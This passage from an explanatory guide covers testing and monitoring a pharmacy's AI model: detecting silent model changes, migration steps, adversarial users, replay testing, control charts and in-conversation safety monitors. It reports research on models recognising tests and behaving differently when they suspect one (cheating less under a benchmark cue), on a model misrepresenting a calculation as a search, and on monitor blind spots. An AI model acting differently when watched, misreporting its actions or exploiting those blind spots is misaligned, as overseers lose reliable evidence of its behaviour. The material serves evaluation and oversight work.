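A fixed version name does not guarantee fixed behaviour. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported large differences between openly different versions of ChatGPT released at different times. In the same year, Ma, Yang and Kästner explained that ordinary regression testing works poorly on rented models because the supplier controls updates, small changes to a prompt can affect the results, and the outputs vary. More recent research looks for changes in behaviour under an unchanged version name.

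Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test for model changes by sending the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which show how likely each of several possible tokens was. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. In experiments, it could detect a single extra step of training. The researchers checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services. No supplier confirmed a change. The method would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

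A later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short inputs for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. After even a tiny change to the model, it tends to return the same one every time. The researchers monitored 53 low-cost services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One supplier's public records confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

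The pharmacy may be unable to use either method. Many services do not return log probabilities, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface. The second method also fails if the supplier hides the model's reasoning, because the first visible word is then not the first token the model generates.

A less sensitive alternative works with any text. *You've Changed* (2025) collects a model's replies at different times and compares simple features, such as word count and the share of words longer than six letters. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of values could have come from the same distribution. The pharmacy could send the same 50 questions every day and compare the replies with those from the week of the release test.

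None of these detectors shows whether a change affects how often the assistant breaks the pharmacy's rules. A supplier might install new hardware that changes many first tokens without changing any violation rate. The supplier might also change how the model behaves late in a long conversation, which a one-token check could miss. An alarm should therefore trigger a fresh test of the rules, and the nightly trials should continue even without an alarm.

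### Migrating the pharmacy assistant

Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the assistant's model. The chain could proceed as follows:

1. In the first week, it runs the old version on its open scenarios and on 620 sealed scenarios for rule A, and stores the transcripts. After the retirement date, nobody can produce more. If both versions break the rule in 1% of scenarios, half of them the same ones, 620 pairs give 80% power for a margin of one percentage point.
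2. It runs the new model with the old prompt on the open scenarios. Staff read every conversation that was clean before and is now a violation, and repeat those scenarios many times. They edit the prompt only for problems that recur.
3. People label a sample of the new model's replies to check that the grader and the dose filter still work on them. The grader's version stays the same for both assistants.
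4. The chain runs every scenario that has ever produced a prescription dose 150 times. One confirmed dose stops the migration until the developers have fixed the cause.
5. It runs the release tests for all three rules on sealed scenarios, and the paired comparison for rule A on the 620 from the first week. The new version must pass both.
6. It gives the new version a random 5% of conversations for two weeks, or about 5,000, while the old version handles the rest. This can reveal unexpected problems and a sharp rise in complaints. It says little about rule C, because only about 500 of the conversations will concern prescriptions.
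7. It completes the switch at least two weeks before the old model retires, so that it can still switch back. It then starts daily change detection on the new model.

If the new version meets every limit but fails the comparison with the old one, the chain can keep the old version while it tries to improve the new one. Once the old model is no longer available, the board has to decide whether to accept an assistant that meets the limits but may be worse than before. If the new version fails a limit, the chain should try another model or pass the affected conversations to staff, rather than raise the limit because the deadline is close.

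## What a passed test does not show

Even if the new version passes its release tests and takes over all the pharmacy's conversations, each upper bound still applies only to conversations like those the chain sampled. More trials can lower the bound, but they do not extend it to other kinds of conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on evaluations somebody built.

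### Customers the scenarios leave out

If the scenarios leave out a group that makes up a share *w* of real conversations, the violation rate in use is

$$p_{\text{use}}=(1-w)\,p_{\text{test}}+w\,p_{\text{group}}$$

Suppose the assistant breaks rule A in 0.5% of the tested conversations, but no test scenario covers cancelling a dead relative's repeat prescription. Such requests make up 1% of conversations, and in half of them the assistant breaks the rule by repeatedly ignoring the customer's grief. The overall violation rate is then 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.995%, almost double the tested rate. At 200,000 conversations a month, that is 1,990 violations instead of 1,000.

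Violations in a small overlooked group of conversations can fit within rule A's limit of 2% but still exceed rule C's limit of two doses a month. If the assistant is already at rule C's limit, an overlooked group of only 20 conversations a month with a 10% violation rate adds two doses, doubling the number to four.

If the chain contains no information about the missing group, the only safe assumption is a violation rate of 100%. If the test gives an upper bound *u* and the scenarios leave out a share *w* of conversations, the bound for real use is (1 − *w*)*u* + *w*. When the scenarios leave out 1% of conversations, no number of trials can bring the bound below 1%. A claim of 0.1% for rule B therefore depends on a judgement that the missing conversations are not very different from the tested ones.

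Sampling scenarios from the logs helps, but the operational profile changes with the season and the news. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The rate of the typical kind varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations. Even if the test scenarios matched real use perfectly, the difference in scale that Jones and colleagues describe would remain, because a failure too rare to appear in a test can still appear in the much larger number of real conversations.

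### Users who try to break the rules

Hostile users have no long-run success rate for a test to estimate, because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. Once one of them finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it. Even if every attempt to obtain a dose had a fixed 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

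A test can still put an upper bound on the success rate of a specified set of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives results for automated attackers by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Suppose the pharmacy runs such an attacker 299 times, with 50 attempts in each run, and the attacker never gets a dose. If the runs are independent, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the chance of another run succeeding is below 1%. This bound applies only to that attacker with 50 attempts per run, not to 500 attempts or to a person with a new idea.

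The choice of attempts also affects comparisons between versions. OpenAI's fixed set of prompts was designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models do worse on it, and the company warns that their scores do not represent ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so they are a fairer test of whether the new model's resistance generalises. The pharmacy should report who made the attempts, how many and when, and keep the result separate from the bound for ordinary customers.

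### Models that recognise a test

In a fresh session, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

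A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested when no one asks. Developers therefore also search the model's reasoning, the text it writes before replying, for remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of evaluations for misaligned behaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison for another model and warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

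Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the awareness appears to shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts that figure at 43%, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot adjust the safety results for it.

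Models may behave better when they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

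A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with their decisions in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. The pharmacy's measured violation rate could be too low or too high, and the test alone cannot show which.

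### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's remedy is to test new models by replaying real conversations. It takes a conversation up to one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. Williams and colleagues found that all three measures of test awareness on replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's programming tasks with the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

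| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged for seriously misaligned behaviour | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed test awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The awareness rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models, so replaying did not remove the problem. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

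Replays also let developers forecast a violation rate and check it after release. Williams and colleagues found that, for misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories. However, for GPT-5.4, replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, or 21 times as often. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service.

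OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts of this kind, such as that 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When the company replayed the previous model's conversations using that model again, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. If the pharmacy measured a rate of 0.01% for rule B, an error by a factor of 1.5 would not matter, but a factor of 21 would put the true rate at twice the limit.

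A chain with an assistant already in service can test a new version by replaying its own logs. A chain without logs could try public conversations, but Williams and colleagues found these less accurate, with an average error factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. A replay also keeps the old version's earlier replies, so it may hide persona drift that the new version would develop over 12 messages, and the chain still needs full simulated conversations.

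Those simulations should resemble the live service. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested: the task and the test environment. A task that looks like a test does little harm to the result if real users bring the same task, because the model would be equally suspicious with them. For example, customers do ask "Are you a real person?", though it may sound like a test question. An order numbered 12345 for a customer called Test User is a cue from the test environment, and the chain should remove it.

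### Behaviours nobody defined

The pharmacy's rules don't forbid the assistant from promising that a pharmacist will ring back. If the new version starts making such promises, it can pass every test while customers are left waiting for a call. OpenAI's release checks missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in the same way.

The chain can look for such behaviour by having people read random conversations without a checklist. Two hundred conversations have an 87% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in one in 1,000. The readers also have to notice the behaviour when it appears.

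A model can read far more conversations than a person can. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the search would find rarer ones.

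### Monitoring after release

Monitoring continues the test on real customer conversations, and a staged release limits the harm a fault can do before monitoring finds it. If a fault made the assistant state a dose in 1% of prescription conversations, it would do so 200 times a month at full release, but 10 times a month if only 5% of customers had the new version.

The chain can then grade a random sample each month, say 2,000 of its 200,000 conversations, for rule B. It should expect two violations if the rate is at the 0.1% limit and four if the rate has doubled. The actual counts at these two rates overlap so much that an alarm set at five or more violations would catch the doubling in a given month only 37% of the time.

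| Conversations graded | Expected at the limit | Expected at double the limit | Alarm at | False alarms at the limit | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in one month | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 6,000 over three months | 6 | 12 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 20,000 in one month | 20 | 40 | 28 | 5% | 98% |

Grading ten times as many conversations makes the doubling easy to detect. As in the release tests, a model would grade the conversations and people would review the ones it flags. The chain should also grade all 400 or so conversations in which a customer asks whether a person is writing, since a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about four of them.

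User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but they cannot provide a violation rate because customers don't notice every violation. Many will complain about a rude reply, but a customer who believes that Maya is a person won't know that there is anything to report.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the count for each period against an alarm line, traditionally set three standard deviations above the expected count. With 2,000 conversations a month and violations expected at the limit for rule B, the alarm comes at seven violations. False alarms would come about once in 18 years, but the chart would take nine months on average to detect a doubling of the violation rate. With 20,000 conversations a month, the alarm comes at 34 violations, and the chart has an 85% chance of detecting a doubling in its first full month.

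A sequential alarm carries evidence over from one month to the next. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a common form, resembles Wald's test, except that the score can never fall below zero, so months of good behaviour cannot hide a later decline. When the alarm is designed to detect a doubling of the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, each violation adds 0.693 to the score and each clean conversation subtracts 0.001. With an alarm at a score of 3, an assistant at the 0.1% limit sets off a false alarm about once in 69,000 graded conversations, and a doubling triggers the alarm after about 5,900 on average. At 2,000 conversations a month, that is one false alarm in about three years and a delay of three months. At 20,000 a month, the delay falls to nine days, but false alarms come every three or four months unless the chain raises the alarm level.

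### Stopping a conversation in progress

Monthly counts come too late to help a customer who has just received a dose. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that works during the conversation. After each step, a second model scores how safe the conversation looks, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The product can then stop the reply or call a person.

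Labelled conversations determine the threshold. If *k* of *n* safe conversations would set off an alarm, and the chain accepts a false-alarm rate of ε, it chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

With 999 safe conversations and a target of 1%, *k* can be at most nine. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% on average over all the sets of conversations that the chain might have labelled. A stricter version uses a Clopper–Pearson bound to keep the rate at or below 1% for at least 95% of those sets, which limits *k* to four. Even a 1% rate would interrupt about 2,000 good conversations a month.

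In experiments on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, this simple monitor kept false alarms within the target and raised correct alarms earlier than more complicated sequential methods. How many failures it caught depended on the scoring model. It caught almost all of them in one set of harmful replies, where the scoring model had been trained for that task, but under 80% in longer hostile conversations scored by a general safety model. The guarantee assumes that the labelled conversations resemble those in live use, so overlooking a group of customers can make the monitor unreliable, just as it does the test.

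### Privacy and who gets monitored

Pharmacy conversations contain health information, so the chain needs a lawful basis for reading them, and should remove names, restrict access and delete the text after a set time. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details automatically and published only aggregate results. They excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, and say their estimates best describe the remaining users.

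The same selection could mislead the pharmacy. Suppose 60% of customers agree to monitoring, and the assistant breaks rule A in 0.5% of their conversations and 2% of everyone else's. The sample will show a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 1.1%. To reduce this bias, an automatic grader could check all conversations and store only the verdicts, if the law and the chain's privacy notice allow it.

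### When to roll back

A rollback criterion is a result that makes the chain return to the previous version. As with the limits, the chain should set these criteria before release. It could roll back if a month's random sample of 2,000 contains at least 52 violations of rule A or at least five of rule B. For each rule, an assistant exactly at the limit would reach that number by chance in at most about one month in 19.

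The random sample is too small to test rule C, because an assistant at the limit would produce an average of only 0.02 violations in it. The chain should instead apply rule C's full grading process, including the pharmacist's review, to every prescription conversation. During a two-week stage with 5% of customers, an assistant at the limit has only a 5% chance of stating any dose, so one confirmed dose is enough reason to roll back. At full release, even an acceptable assistant will state a dose in most months, so a single dose should lead to an investigation, and five in a month to a rollback. If the supplier has already retired the old model, the chain can pass prescription conversations to pharmacists instead.

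Each confirmed violation should also become a test scenario, with the customer's personal details removed and the wording varied in several ways. OpenAI similarly retests new models on attacks that succeeded in the past. These scenarios show whether an old fault has returned, but they are not a random sample of conversations. Suppose the chain adds 100 past failures to 1,000 randomly sampled scenarios, and the assistant breaks rule A in 20 of the past failures and five of the random scenarios. The combined rate is 2.3%, which is over the limit, although the random scenarios suggest a rate of about 0.5% for customers. If the developers then fix all 20, the combined rate falls to 0.45%, even if the assistant behaves no differently in other conversations. The chain should report the two sets separately and regularly refresh the random set with scenarios from recent conversations.
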